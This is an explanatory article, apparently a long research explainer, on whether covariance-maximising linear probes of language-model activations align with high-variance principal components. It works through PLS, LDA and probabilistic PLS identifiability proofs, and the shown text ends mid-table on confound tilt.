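# Do covariance-maximising linear probes collapse onto high-variance directions in model activations, and how can one tell?

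## Probes, covariance and variance: the background

A linear probe is a direction in a neural network's internal activity that researchers use to read off a property of the input, such as whether a statement is true or whether a restaurant review is favourable. Probing is a standard method of interpretability research, the study of what networks represent and compute. Researchers fit a probe on labelled examples, then use it to read the property off new inputs and to steer the network, which means changing its behaviour by pushing its activity along the same direction.

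One popular way to choose a linear probe's direction is to take the one whose readings covary most with the label. But covariance grows with variance, so this method may select a direction along which the network's activity varies a lot for reasons that have little to do with the label.

### Activations and probes

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token at each layer. In a transformer, the design behind current language models, the activation is the sum of the token's initial vector and the outputs of all the blocks up to that layer. Each activation in Llama-2-7B, a model Meta released in 2023, has 4,096 numbers.

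A probe w is a vector with the same number of entries as the activation x. Its score for an input is the dot product w·x, which depends only on the activation's component along w. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, define a probe this way and grade it by the probability that a random example with the property scores higher than a random example without it, which is one half for a probe that does no better than chance.

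The simplest way to obtain w is to subtract the mean activation of the examples without the property from the mean activation of the examples with it. This difference-in-means probe is the mass-mean probe of *The Geometry of Truth* (2023). Sadeghi and Becker note that it is also, up to scale, the steering vector used in contrastive activation addition and the "refusal direction" in work on why models decline requests.

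### Variance along a direction

In a toy network with only two activations, each example is a point on a plane. Half the examples are true statements and half are false. Each class forms a wide, flat cloud, with a standard deviation of 10 horizontally and 1 vertically. Text length might cause the horizontal spread. The cloud of true statements is centred 2 units above the cloud of false ones.

The covariance matrix Σ of the activations is a square table with the variance of each coordinate on the diagonal and the covariance of each pair of coordinates elsewhere. The variance along any unit vector u (a vector of length one) is uᵀΣu. The eigenvectors of Σ are perpendicular directions whose scores are uncorrelated with one another, and the eigenvalue of each is the variance along it. Ordered from largest eigenvalue to smallest, these directions are the principal components, and the first has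 the largest variance of any direction. The explained variance of a component is its eigenvalue divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues.

On the sheet of paper, the first principal component is horizontal, with a variance of 100. The second is vertical, with a variance of 2, half from the spread within each class and half from the gap between classes. The first component therefore explains 98% of the variance but carries no information about truth.

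A real network's activations have thousands of principal components, so one needs to measure how much of a probe lies on each. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, square the probe's weight on a component and divide by the sum of the squared weights over all components. They call the result "mass"; a more descriptive name is "eigenvector share". The shares sum to one, and a random direction in 4,096 dimensions has an average share of about 0.02% on each component. A probe has collapsed, in the sense suspected above, if most of its share is on the first component or the first few and the label is not the reason.

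### The covariance direction

Subtract the mean from the activations x and from the label y, which may be a class or a number. The covariance direction is the unit vector u for which the score u·x has the largest covariance with y. Finding it takes three lines:

1. cov(u·x, y) = E[(u·x)y] = u·E[xy] = u·c, where c = cov(x, y) lists the covariance of each coordinate with the label.
2. u·c ≤ ‖u‖‖c‖ = ‖c‖, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.
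3. Equality holds only when u points the same way as c, so u = c/‖c‖.

The covariance-maximising direction can be computed without a search or a matrix inversion. Computing it is also the first step of partial least squares (PLS), a family of methods that extract components of maximal covariance between two sets of variables. In *The Degrees of Freedom of Partial Least Squares Regression*, Krämer and Sugiyama (2011) define the first weight vector as the one that maximises the squared covariance with the response, and arrive at the same vector, up to scale. To get further components, the algorithm removes from the data what the earlier components account for and repeats the step.

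Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, also used PLS, to look for the directions in which a language model stores facts such as a person's year of birth. They chose it over principal component analysis because PLS finds directions that covary with the years, while principal component analysis doesn't use the years at all. Seven PLS components of Llama 2 13B's 5,120-dimensional activations were enough to predict the model's answers about birth years with an R² of 0.91 (a perfect fit is 1).

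For a two-class label the covariance direction turns out to be the difference-in-means probe. Let y be 1 for a share p of the examples and 0 for the rest, with class means μ₁ and μ₀. Then

cov(x, y) = E[xy] − E[x]E[y] = pμ₁ − p(pμ₁ + (1−p)μ₀) = p(1−p)(μ₁ − μ₀).

*Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) derives the same identity for image classifiers. The factor p(1−p) is the variance of the label, so class balance changes the length of the covariance vector but not its direction. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) relied on this equivalence when comparing probes on two language models, and left out one-component PLS because it duplicates the mean difference.

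Krämer and Sugiyama, like Klein, first rescale every coordinate to unit variance, so the equality holds for the rescaled activations. This matters because PLS gives different results when the scale of the variables changes, as the tutorial *Finding the needle in high-dimensional haystack* (2018) points out. Unlike whitening, this rescaling does not make the variance equal in every direction. If two coordinates have unit variance and a correlation of 0.98, the diagonal direction still explains 99% of their total variance.

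If we reverse the prediction problem and fit the activation as a linear function of the label by least squares, the slope is the covariance direction up to scale. Taddy (2010), in *Multinomial Inverse Regression for Text Analysis*, gives this reading of PLS and shows that an index of partisan "slant" in the speeches of US politicians is first-order PLS. So a difference-in-means probe describes how the activations change, on average, when the label changes. This differs from the best rule for telling the classes apart, and much of the disagreement about probes is over which of the two people want.

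### Where variance comes in

Covariance splits into three factors:

cov(u·x, y) = corr(u·x, y) × sd(u·x) × sd(y).

The label's standard deviation is the same for every direction, so a covariance-maximising probe picks the direction with the largest product of two quantities: the correlation between the activations along that direction and the label, and the standard deviation of those activations. The probe can therefore pick a direction that correlates weakly with the label if the activations vary enough along it.

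On the sheet of paper, for example, shifting the upper cigar 2 units to the right as well makes the class means differ by 2 in both coordinates. The horizontal score now has a correlation of only 0.10 with truth, while the vertical score has a correlation of 0.71. But their standard deviations are about 10 and 1.4, so the two covariances are equal. The covariance direction therefore points up at 45 degrees, and about half of its squared length lies on the first principal component.

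Statisticians have described this property as both a strength and a weakness. *Copula-based functional Bayes classification with principal components and partial least squares* (2019) recommends PLS because the top principal components may have a large spread within each group but almost no difference between the group means. *Kernel Multivariate Analysis Framework for Supervised Subspace Learning* (Arenas-García, Petersen and colleagues, 2013) warns that PLS over-emphasises directions of very high variance even when they correlate only slightly with the target. Both are right, because the first compares PLS with principal component analysis, which ignores the labels, and the second compares it with canonical correlation analysis, which divides out the variance.

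The table shows the usual methods for one two-class label. Σ_W is the within-class covariance matrix, which measures the spread of examples around their own class mean.

| Method | What it maximises | Resulting direction | Role of variance along a direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal component analysis | variance of u·x | first eigenvector of Σ | sole criterion; no labels |
| PLS, first component | covariance of u·x and y | μ₁ − μ₀ | multiplies the correlation |
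| Canonical correlation analysis | correlation of u·x and y | Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀) | cancels |
| Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) | between-class variance over within-class variance | Σ_W⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀) | counts against a direction if it lies within the classes |
| Logistic regression | likelihood of the labels | no closed formula | as in LDA, if the classes are Gaussian with equal covariance |

With a single two-class label, canonical correlation and LDA give the same line. In the example with the shifted cigars, the first principal component is 0.6 degrees above the horizontal, the difference in means 45 degrees and the LDA direction 89.4 degrees. These directions would differ less if the noise were isotropic, that is, equal in every direction. *A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space* (2024) describes the difference in means as the special case of LDA with isotropic noise. Sadeghi and Becker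 connect the difference in means and LDA through an adjustable parameter λ in the formula (Σ_W + λI)⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀), where I is the identity matrix. A large λ outweighs the differences in variance and gives the mean difference, while a small λ gives LDA, provided there are enough examples for Σ_W to have an inverse.

*The Geometry of Truth* contains a proof that logistic regression agrees with LDA given infinite data and equal class covariances. But activations often have more dimensions than there are examples. The classes are then perfectly separable, and as the penalty on the weights goes to zero, logistic regression approaches the separator with the widest margin. Pahde and colleagues also consider what happens when one coordinate is multiplied by a constant. This multiplies the mean difference in that coordinate by the same constant, but divides the corresponding weight of an unpenalised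 logistic regression by it.

A probe can depart from the LDA direction without being wrong. *The Geometry of Truth* gives an example in which truth and another feature vary independently, but their directions are not perpendicular. The difference in means recovers the truth direction, while logistic regression tilts away from it to reduce interference from the other feature. Likewise, if truth really moves the activations 2 units up and 2 to the right, then 45 degrees is the correct direction for truth, even though a near-vertical probe classifies better.

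Because a direction's covariance with the target is proportional to the product of its correlation with the target and its standard deviation, a direction with zero correlation has zero covariance, however large its variance. Emneby and colleagues make this point about ridge regression, in which a high-variance direction unrelated to the target gets zero weight. Ridge regression is a form of least squares with a penalty on large weights, and its solution approaches the covariance direction as the penalty grows. Variance can only magnify a correlation that is already in the sample, so checking a suspicious probe means finding out where that correlation came from.

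### Four ways to end up on a high-variance direction

If a difference-in-means probe lies mostly on the first principal component, there are four possible explanations, and the eigenvector share alone is not enough to distinguish them.

Model-forced alignment follows from the assumptions of a statistical model, whatever the data, so it would be a fault in the method. The idea comes from *On some limitations of probabilistic models for dimension-reduction* (2020), which has a theorem showing that the assumptions of certain probabilistic versions of PLS force the weights onto principal components.

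Sampling tilt comes from having too few examples. Along a direction with no true relation to the label, the covariance in a sample of n examples is typically sd(u·x) × sd(y)/√n, as Emneby and colleagues set out. For the original cigars, one directly above the other, the true covariance with the label is 0.5 vertically and zero horizontally. With 100 examples, chance typically contributes a horizontal covariance of 10 × 0.5/10 = 0.5, enough to turn the probe by 45 degrees. With 10,000 examples, it contributes 0.05 and the probe turns by less than 6 degrees. The squared sampling error in the covariance is proportional to the variance along the direction, so a probe for coin-flip labels will spread over the principal components roughly in proportion to their explained variance. This will look like a collapse even though the labels are unrelated to the activations.

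Confound tilt arises when a nuisance factor, something other than the labelled property that varies in the activations, is correlated with the label in the dataset. Suppose the property shifts the activation by a vector a and the nuisance shifts it by b. A share ρ of the positive examples have the nuisance, and the same share of the negative examples lack it. The difference in means is then a + (2ρ − 1)b. At ρ = 0.5 the nuisance cancels out. At ρ = 0.9 four fifths of b remains, and if b is five times as long as a, the probe mostly measures the nuisance. Adding more examples with the same ρ does not help. In practice, Klein found that probes picked up a nuisance when it was correlated with the label in the training data, and that most of the systematic effect vanished when it was not.

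*Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026) reports what looks like another case. The mean activation differences for several properties lay nearly along one line, apparently because they shared a signal that the prompt had been modified. Trained probes for the same properties were nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine of 0.05 in Qwen3-235B. However, this shared direction is the dominant component of the activation differences, and it need not be a top component of the activations themselves.

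A correct probe has to point in a high-variance direction when the labelled property itself accounts for much of the variance. If the two cigars were 30 units apart instead of 2, the vertical variance would rise from 2 to 226, and the truth direction would become the first principal component. Something similar may be true of birth years in Llama-2-7B, where Emneby and colleagues found that the regression probes that best steered the model's answers pointed in high-variance directions.

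## Proofs about latent-variable models: when the weights must be top eigenvectors

A latent-variable model generates data by drawing a few hidden numbers at random, spreading them over many observed variables with fixed weights, and adding noise. Statisticians have reformulated principal component analysis (PCA), canonical correlation analysis and PLS as latent-variable models because having a likelihood lets them handle missing values and compute standard errors for the weights. Each reformulation adds assumptions about the data, and in one version of PLS these assumptions produce model-forced alignment.

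### Probabilistic PCA

Tipping and Bishop, in *Probabilistic principal component analysis* (1999), showed that maximum likelihood in a simple latent-variable model recovers the principal axes of a dataset. For one observation z of d variables, written as a row, the model is

z = vAᵀ + g.

Here v holds r independent latent variables with variance 1, where r is smaller than d, A is a d-by-r matrix of weights, and g is isotropic Gaussian noise with variance σ². The covariance matrix of z is AAᵀ + σ²I.

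The data carry information about A only through the product AAᵀ. If R is any r-by-r rotation, then (AR)(AR)ᵀ = ARRᵀAᵀ = AAᵀ, so the weights AR fit exactly as well as A. For example, with two latent variables, rotating both latent axes by 30 degrees and the weights to match leaves the distribution of z unchanged. The data determine the plane that the weights span but not the axes within it. Statisticians call such a model unidentifiable because more than one set of parameter values produces the same distribution.

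An appendix to the 2020 version of *On some limitations of probabilistic models for dimension-reduction* removes most of the ambiguity by requiring the weight vectors to be perpendicular and of length one, while letting the latent variables have different variances. With V for the new weights and D for the diagonal matrix of latent variances, the covariance matrix of z becomes VDVᵀ + σ²I. The family of distributions is the same as before, since A = VD^½ converts one form into the other. If the latent variances all differ, the columns of V are unique up to sign, and they are the top r principal components. If two variances are equal, the corresponding two columns can still rotate within the plane they span.

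Whether the weights span the top principal components depends on the form of the noise. Factor analysis, an older relative of probabilistic PCA, gives each observed variable its own noise variance, and its weights generally do not span those components.

### The probabilistic PLS model

el Bouhaddani, Uh and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistic partial least squares model*, wanted PLS weights that researchers could compare between studies. They had measurements of sugar chains attached to two subclasses of an antibody, 20 per subclass, from two Croatian cohorts of 951 and 796 people. If the weights can rotate freely, a difference between the cohorts may mean nothing. So they wrote down a model of two sets of variables, x with p entries and y with q, whose weights they could prove to be unique up to sign:

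x = tWᵀ + e

y = uCᵀ + f

u = tB + h

In these equations u is a set of latent variables, not a direction as in the previous section. Both t and u have r entries. W (p by r) and C (q by r) hold the weights, B is a diagonal matrix of regression coefficients b₁ to bᵣ, and e, f and h are independent Gaussian noise. S is the covariance matrix of t, with variances s₁ to sᵣ on its diagonal. Only the third equation links x and y.

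The model comes with a list of constraints, most of which rule out some way of changing the parameters without changing the distribution.

| Constraint | Purpose |
|---|---|
| W and C have perpendicular columns of length one, and S is diagonal | Prevents free rotation: rotated latent variables tR have covariance RᵀSR, which is generally not diagonal |
| Every bₖ is positive | Fixes the sign of C relative to W; no loss of generality, since tₖ and −tₖ have the same distribution |
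| The products sₖbₖ strictly decrease with k | Fixes the order of the components and keeps any two from being interchangeable |
| r is smaller than both p and q | Leaves at least one direction in x, and one in y, that contains only noise |
| e, f and h are each isotropic, with variances σₑ², σ_f² and σₕ² | Reduces each noise term to one unknown number |

The last two constraints work together. The covariance between x and y determines W, C and the products sₖbₖ, but not sₖ and bₖ individually. To separate them, el Bouhaddani and colleagues take a unit vector perpendicular to every column of W, which exists because r is smaller than p. The variance of x along that vector is σₑ². Subtracting σₑ²I from the covariance matrix of x leaves WSWᵀ, which gives each sₖ and therefore each bₖ. The covariance matrix of y then gives the two remaining noise variances.

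Their simulations showed a possible problem with the new method. It beat probabilistic canonical correlation analysis but did about as well as probabilistic PCA in most scenarios, which is odd for a method meant to find the relationship between x and y. The antibody results raised the same concern, because the first component gave every sugar chain about the same weight. The first principal component tends to do this too when the variables are all positively correlated, as most of these were.

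### The theorem and its proof

Lola Étiévant and Vivian Viallon explained the resemblance in *On some limitations of probabilistic models for dimension-reduction*. They proved that, under this model, the columns of W are always eigenvectors of the covariance matrix of x with the r largest eigenvalues, and that the same holds for C and y. The proof uses only the covariance matrices. Let wₖ be the k-th column of W.

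1. The noise terms are independent of t and of one another, so Cov(x, y) = W Cov(t, u) Cᵀ = WSBCᵀ.
2. This product is already a singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as perpendicular unit vectors on the left, a diagonal matrix in the middle and perpendicular unit vectors on the right. Since the diagonal entries sₖbₖ are positive and all different, the decomposition is unique up to sign. The columns of W and C are therefore the singular vectors of Cov(x, y), which are the pairs of directions with the largest covariance. The symmetric version of PLS, PLS-SVD, looks for exactly these pairs.
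3. The covariance matrix of x is Var(x) = WSWᵀ + σₑ²I.
4. Multiplying it by wₖ gives Var(x)wₖ = sₖwₖ + σₑ²wₖ = (sₖ + σₑ²)wₖ, because the columns of W are perpendicular and have length one. So wₖ is an eigenvector, with eigenvalue sₖ + σₑ².
5. For a vector v perpendicular to every column of W, the first term vanishes and Var(x)v = σₑ²v. There are p − r such directions at right angles to one another, all with eigenvalue σₑ².
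6. Every sₖ is positive, so the r eigenvalues from step 4 are larger than the p − r eigenvalues from step 5.

The covariance matrix of y is C(B²S + σₕ²I)Cᵀ + σ_f²I. By the same argument, its eigenvalues are bₖ²sₖ + σₕ² + σ_f² along the columns of C and σ_f² in every direction orthogonal to them.

Steps 3 to 6 do not use y. If the latent variances all differ, running PCA on the x data alone and keeping the first r components gives every column of W. The y data add only the order of the columns and the strength of each link. If two latent variances are equal, x alone determines the plane of the two weight vectors, but finding the vectors within it requires the covariance with y. They are still top eigenvectors, because any perpendicular pair in that plane would be.

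Étiévant and Viallon describe the model as two probabilistic PCA models joined by the equation for u. They conclude that the model is wrong for most real datasets and that, where it is right, two separate PCAs are often enough to find the weights. They report simulations in which fitting the model to data that violated its assumptions gave weights close to the principal components.

### The top r components, in any order

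By the theorem, the weights are among the top r principal components, but the direction of largest covariance need not be the first component. The eigenvalues are ordered by sₖ and the covariances by sₖbₖ, where each bₖ can be any positive number.

For example, Étiévant and Viallon's first simulation has 20 variables in x, three latent variables, and noise of variance 0.4 in every direction.

| Latent variable | Its variance | Covariance with y | Eigenvalue of Var(x) | Share of the variance of x |
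|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.00 | 1.50 | 1.40 | 13.3% |
| Second | 0.82 | 1.66 | 1.22 | 11.6% |
| Third | 0.67 | 1.83 | 1.07 | 10.2% |

Of the three latent variables, the one that contributes the least variance to x has the strongest covariance. The covariance-maximising direction is therefore the third principal component of x, and its eigenvector share on the first is zero.

These covariances probably result from a misprint. Étiévant and Viallon took the values from el Bouhaddani and colleagues, but their version of the formula for bₖ omits a minus sign. The formula also appears, with the minus sign, in *Statistical integration of diverse omics data* (el Bouhaddani, 2020). With the minus sign, the covariances are 1.50, 0.91 and 0.55, in the same order as the variances, and the noise variances in the simulation fit these values better. The example is still valid as a hypothetical, because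 the model allows the rising values once the components are renumbered so that the largest covariance comes first.

How much the theorem restricts the weights also depends on r. With three latent variables and 20 observed ones, it confines them to a small part of the space. With 2,000 latent variables and 4,096 observed ones, it would exclude only the lower half of the components, and a direction with very little variance could still satisfy it.

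### The role of isotropic noise

Step 4 works because isotropic noise contributes the same amount in every direction, so adding it to WSWᵀ leaves the eigenvectors alone. If the noise has a general covariance matrix Ψₑ, the same multiplication gives

Var(x)wₖ = sₖwₖ + Ψₑwₖ.

Now wₖ is an eigenvector of Var(x) only if it is also an eigenvector of Ψₑ. Even then, it may not be among the top r eigenvectors, because the noise could be larger in other directions.

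The two flat clouds from the previous section show the second case. The gap between them acts as a latent variable on the vertical axis, but the horizontal noise is larger, so the weight vector is the second principal component. If the clouds were round, with a noise variance of 1 in both directions, the total variance would be 1 horizontally and 2 vertically, and the weight vector would be the first principal component.

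Isotropic noise implies that x has no structure beyond what it shares with y. If x varies more in one direction than in another, the difference can come only from t, which is also the model's only link between x and y. Under this assumption, the weights should lie on high-variance directions. But the model can't describe data in which x varies strongly for reasons unrelated to y. El Bouhaddani and colleagues acknowledged that they had ignored differences in error structure between kinds of biological measurement, and suggested giving x and y additional latent variables of their own.

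Étiévant and Viallon changed the noise instead. Their extended model is

x = tWᵀ + e, y = tCᵀ + f,

where e and f are independent and may have any covariance matrices, Ψₑ and Ψ_f. W and C still have perpendicular columns of length one, and the latent variances s₁ to sᵣ strictly decrease. The covariance between x and y is now WSCᵀ, and the covariance matrix of x is WSWᵀ + Ψₑ.

The weights are still identifiable. Suppose two sets of parameters give the same distribution. Their covariances between x and y are then equal, so by the argument of step 2 they have the same S, and the same W and C up to sign. Subtracting WSWᵀ from the covariance matrix of x therefore gives the same Ψₑ for both, and the matching subtraction for y gives the same Ψ_f. The proof does not require a noise-only direction, because the covariance between x and y determines W up to sign. In general, the covariance matrix of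 x alone does not.

The extended model must omit u and B. If it kept B and allowed noise of any form, one could raise sₖ, lower bₖ to keep their product constant, and subtract the extra variance from Ψₑ. No amount of data would distinguish the two versions.

The extended model is also harder to fit. The original model has formulas for updating W and C at each step of the fitting algorithm, but the extended one requires a numerical search over matrices with perpendicular unit columns. Étiévant and Viallon sketch an algorithm for this but have not fully worked it out. They note that ordinary PLS-SVD, a singular value decomposition of the sample covariance between x and y, would estimate W and C without that algorithm.

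The extended model also restricts the covariance between x and y. A latent variable with variance sₖ adds sₖ to the variance of x along wₖ, to the variance of y along the matching column of C, and to the covariance between the two, so that covariance can never exceed either variance. If x has a variance of 100 along some direction and y has a variance of 0.25, a correlation of 0.9 means a covariance of 4.5, which the model can't produce unless we rescale y. Probabilistic canonical correlation analysis, which Bach and Jordan published in 2005, avoids this restriction. It has the same two equations and the same general noise, but it fixes the latent variances at 1 and lets the columns of W and C have any length and angle.

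### Related models and Arai's identifiability proof

A probabilistic version of PLS regression that Li and colleagues published in 2015 has the same problem. It uses a single set of latent variables and isotropic noise. In the 2020 version of their paper, Étiévant and Viallon wrote only that the model's weights for x seemed to be recoverable from x alone. The final version shows that these weights can be recovered from x alone, up to a rotation, whenever there are fewer latent variables than x variables, even if there are more latent variables than y variables.

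In the model of Li and colleagues, the columns of W need not be perpendicular, but they still span the same subspace as the top r principal components. Isotropic noise is therefore enough to determine the subspace. The further assumption that the columns are perpendicular unit vectors is needed only to make each weight vector coincide with an eigenvector.

In 2016, Zheng and colleagues proposed a remedy similar to the one el Bouhaddani and colleagues later suggested. Zheng and colleagues' model gives x its own latent variables, v, with weights Q, so that x = tWᵀ + vQᵀ + e, and gives each observed variable a separate noise variance. Étiévant and Viallon point out that the additional latent variables have the same effect on W as general noise does in their own model, so that in general one can no longer find W from x alone.

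Arai (2025), in *Identifiability and improper solutions in the probabilistic partial least squares regression*, proved that the weights in the model of Zheng and colleagues are unique under one more constraint, that the latent variables explain the same fraction, h², of the variance of every observed variable. The constraint is meant to stop estimated noise variances from falling to zero, a problem that makes the latent variables hard to interpret. Once each variable is rescaled to unit variance, every noise variance is 1 − h², so the noise is isotropic again.

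Arai's proof recovers the parameters from the correlation matrix in four steps:

1. There are fewer latent variables than observed ones, so the smallest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix is 1 − h². This gives h.
2. Removing the noise from the y block leaves CCᵀ (with C rescaled). Its eigenvectors and eigenvalues give C, because Arai requires the columns of C to be perpendicular and of different lengths.
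3. The block of correlations between x and y equals WCᵀ. With C known, this gives W.
4. Removing the noise and WWᵀ from the x block leaves QQᵀ, which gives Q in the same way as step 2 gave C.

The second step needs at least as many y variables as shared latent variables, so a single response allows only one.

Arai's proof shows that only one set of weights fits a given distribution, but Arai does not discuss whether those weights must lie on top principal components. Uniqueness does not rule this out, since the model of el Bouhaddani and colleagues is also identifiable and its weights always lie there. The steps of Arai's proof give much of the answer. The weights for y come from the y block alone, and since y has no latent variables of its own, they are still top eigenvectors of y's correlation matrix. The weights that x shares with y come from the correlations between x and y, so they need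 not be eigenvectors of x's correlation matrix.

Some restriction on the x weights can remain. With r shared and m input-specific latent variables, the noise-free part of the x block is WWᵀ + QQᵀ. If r + m is smaller than the number of x variables, the columns of W must lie in the span of the top r + m eigenvectors, by the same reasoning as in step 5 of the original theorem. This restriction disappears once r + m reaches the number of x variables, as it did in Arai's application, which related mutations at seven positions of an HIV protein to resistance to three drugs in 3,264 virus samples. A standard criterion for choosing model size selected three shared and five input-specific latent variables, eight in total for seven x variables.

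Arai also compared predictions on held-out samples. For resistance to saquinavir, the new model had an R² of 0.62 and the model of el Bouhaddani and colleagues had 0.58. For the other two drugs, the R² values differed by less than 0.01. Arai attributes the older model's lower R² to its perpendicular unit weights. But the two models also differ in their noise and in their latent variables for x, so the comparison can't show which constraint lowered the R². Classical PLS, which has no noise model, came within 0.01 of the new model's R² on all three drugs.

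## Whether the theorem reaches a probe: the algebra of a single label

A probe for truth or sentiment relates thousands of activation coordinates to one number, the label. The theorem in *On some limitations of probabilistic models for dimension-reduction* concerns two sets of variables, each with several entries, and its conclusion depends on the form of the noise. A probe meets almost none of the theorem's conditions, but a narrow version of the result holds for a single label. The same algebra shows what can tilt a probe's direction in practice.

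### One label is too few for the model

The model of el Bouhaddani and colleagues requires r, the number of latent variables, to be smaller than both p and q. With one label, q is 1, so r would have to be 0, and a model without latent variables has no weights for the theorem to describe. Probing for ten properties at once would allow up to nine latent variables.

On its own this is a technicality. The model needs a noise-only direction in y to separate two noise variances, σ_f² in the observed variables and σₕ² in the link between the latent variables. With a single label only their sum matters, and fitting a probe doesn't require splitting it. If we drop the constraint on q and keep the others, the model allows exactly one latent variable, because the columns of C must be perpendicular and C now has only one row. The part of the proof about x never used y, so it still holds.

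The restriction to one latent variable matches symmetric versions of PLS but not the regression version. *Relation between PLS and OLS regression* (del Val, Berrendero and Suárez, 2023) points out that in symmetric versions the smaller set of variables limits the number of components, so a single label gives one. In the regression version, only x limits the number. The seven components that Heinzerling and Inui extracted for birth years therefore come from the regression version, and six of them have no counterpart in the probabilistic model.

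### What survives: one factor and isotropic noise

With one latent variable t of variance s, the model for the activations is

x = tw + e,

where w is a unit vector and e is isotropic noise of variance σ², unrelated to the label. Then

cov(x, y) = cov(t, y) w

Var(x) = s wwᵀ + σ²I.

The vector w is the covariance direction by the first line and the first principal component by the second, as in the theorem. The two directions therefore align exactly, however weakly the label depends on t. The argument uses only covariances, so it also holds for a two-class label, which isn't Gaussian. For a difference-in-means probe, we can let t be the label itself. If the noise within each class is isotropic, the difference in means is the first principal component of the activations, even when the classes overlap almost completely.

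In this setting the theorem does apply to probes, but the alignment is harmless. Principal component analysis, covariance maximisation and LDA all give the same direction, so no other linear probe would do better. The one-factor model also implies, implausibly, that the probes for any two properties related to t lie on the same line.

When several latent variables underlie one label, x = t₁w₁ + … + tᵣwᵣ + e, and the covariance direction is the sum of the wₖ, each weighted by cov(tₖ, y). If the noise is isotropic, this sum lies in the span of the top r principal components. It can point anywhere in that span, so it need not be a principal component.

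### A larger nuisance factor breaks the alignment

For a probe, isotropic noise would mean that the activations of true statements vary no more along the directions that track topic, length or format than along a random direction. But according to *Spectral Geometry for Deep Learning* (2026), the covariance of a trained model's activations rarely follows the pattern that pure isotropic noise would produce. *Understanding and Guiding Layer Placement in Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) reports layers of GPT-2 Medium and GPT-2 Large in which the activations concentrate along a few directions.

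One extra factor is enough to break the alignment. Suppose the activations have 100 dimensions and

x = yw + gv + e.

The label y is +1 or −1, equally often. The vectors w and v are perpendicular and of length one. The noise e has variance 1 in every direction. The nuisance g, perhaps text length, has a standard deviation of 10 and is independent of the label. The variance is then 101 along v, 2 along w and 1 in each of the other 98 directions, so v is the first principal component and explains half of the total variance. The covariance with the label is

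cov(x, y) = E[y²]w + E[gy]v + E[ye] = w.

With unlimited data, the difference-in-means probe is exactly w, the second principal component, so its eigenvector share on the first is zero. This would still hold if the standard deviation of g were 1,000 instead of 10.

If w and v are not perpendicular, the probe is still w, but w overlaps with the first principal component. When the angle between w and v is 60 degrees, about 25% of the probe's squared length lies on that component, even without confounding or sampling error. A moderate eigenvector share can therefore result from how the network arranges two features.

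### Fitting a likelihood and computing a covariance

Fitting the probabilistic model to these activations would give a very different answer from the probe. The model has one latent variable and a single noise variance for everything else. If the latent variable lies along w, the noise variance must be about 2 instead of 1 in all the other directions, because it has to include the nuisance. Moving the latent variable to v avoids this and raises the average log-likelihood of the activations by about 32 per example. The label can add at most about 0.35 per example to the log-likelihood, since it accounts for half of the variance along w. The maximum-likelihood weights therefore lie along the nuisance direction, even though it is unrelated to the label.

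A probe has no such trade-off, because it doesn't model the distribution of the activations. Krämer and Sugiyama derive that the first PLS weight vector is proportional to Xᵀy, the sum of each example's activation multiplied by its label. This formula has no noise variance to estimate and no term that rewards explaining variation in x. A probe therefore lacks the mechanism that moves the fitted model's weights onto principal components.

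### Covariance as eigenvalue times regression coefficient

One identity does seem to show that covariance directions favour high variance. Let β be the coefficients of the best linear prediction of y from x. In least squares, β = Σ⁻¹cov(x, y), so multiplying both sides by Σ gives

cov(x, y) = Σβ.

The probe's weight on the k-th principal component is λₖβₖ, where λₖ is the component's eigenvalue (its variance) and βₖ is its regression coefficient. If two components have the same regression coefficient but variances of 100 and 1, their eigenvector shares are in the ratio 10,000 to 1, because the shares are proportional to the squared weights.

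Sadeghi and Becker give the two-class version. Write Δ for μ₁ − μ₀. The total covariance is the within-class part plus the part due to the gap between the means, Σ = Σ_W + p(1−p)ΔΔᵀ. Multiplying it by the LDA direction Σ_W⁻¹Δ gives

ΣΣ_W⁻¹Δ = (1 + p(1−p)ΔᵀΣ_W⁻¹Δ)Δ.

The bracket is a number, so the total covariance turns the LDA direction into the difference in means.

The regression coefficient on the k-th principal component uₖ is βₖ = cov(uₖ·x, y)/λₖ, which already divides by the variance λₖ. Multiplying by λₖ to get the probe's weight only undoes that division, so the probe does not distort a good predictor towards high variance. In the 100-dimensional example, the regression coefficient along v is zero, so the probe's weight there is also zero, even though the variance is 101.

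The identity matters more when β stays fixed while the variances change. *High-Dimensional Nonsparse Regression under Covariate Shift via Importance-Weighted Partial Least Squares* (Lin, Shi and Wang, 2026) studies this situation, assuming that the label depends on x in the same way in two datasets but that the distribution of x differs. Suppose β is 1 along w and 0.02 along v. In a dataset with variances of 2 and 100 along these directions, the covariance direction has weights of 2 and 2, so it lies at 45 degrees to w. In a dataset of texts of nearly equal length, where the variance along v is only 1, the weights are 2 and 0.02 and the angle is about half a degree. The best linear rule for predicting the label is the same in both datasets, but the two probes point about 44 degrees apart.

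Lin and colleagues constructed an example with 1,000 predictors in which the population PLS coefficients moved further apart as the shift between datasets grew, whether they kept one, two or ten components. To remedy this, they weight the examples to resemble the target dataset before computing the covariances. For a probe, this means the choice of texts can change the direction even with unlimited data and perfect labels.

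The identity alone implies little about the first component, as a population model of PLS that Helland proposed in 1990 shows. *On the diversity and similarity of mathematical models in science* (2022) describes a model with m factors as one in which β is a combination of exactly m eigenvectors of Σ, with no condition on which ones. If m is 1, then Σβ points the same way as β, and the probe is exactly a principal component, but it could be any of them, including the last.

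### The confound term and the sampling term

Confound tilt and sampling tilt can each put a nuisance direction into a probe. To see how large they are, let the property shift the activation by ya, let the nuisance have any correlation with the label, and keep the remaining noise unrelated to it:

cov(x, y) = Var(y)a + corr(g, y) sd(g) sd(y) v.

For a balanced label of ±1, both the variance and the standard deviation of y are 1, so the confound term is the correlation times the nuisance factor's standard deviation. This is where high variance becomes dangerous, because a correlation too small to notice can outweigh the property. With a standard deviation of 10 and a property shift of length 1, the share of the probe's squared length on v is:

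| Correlation of nuisance and label | Length of the confound term | Share on v |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 20% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 2 | 80% |
| 0.3 | 3 | 90% |

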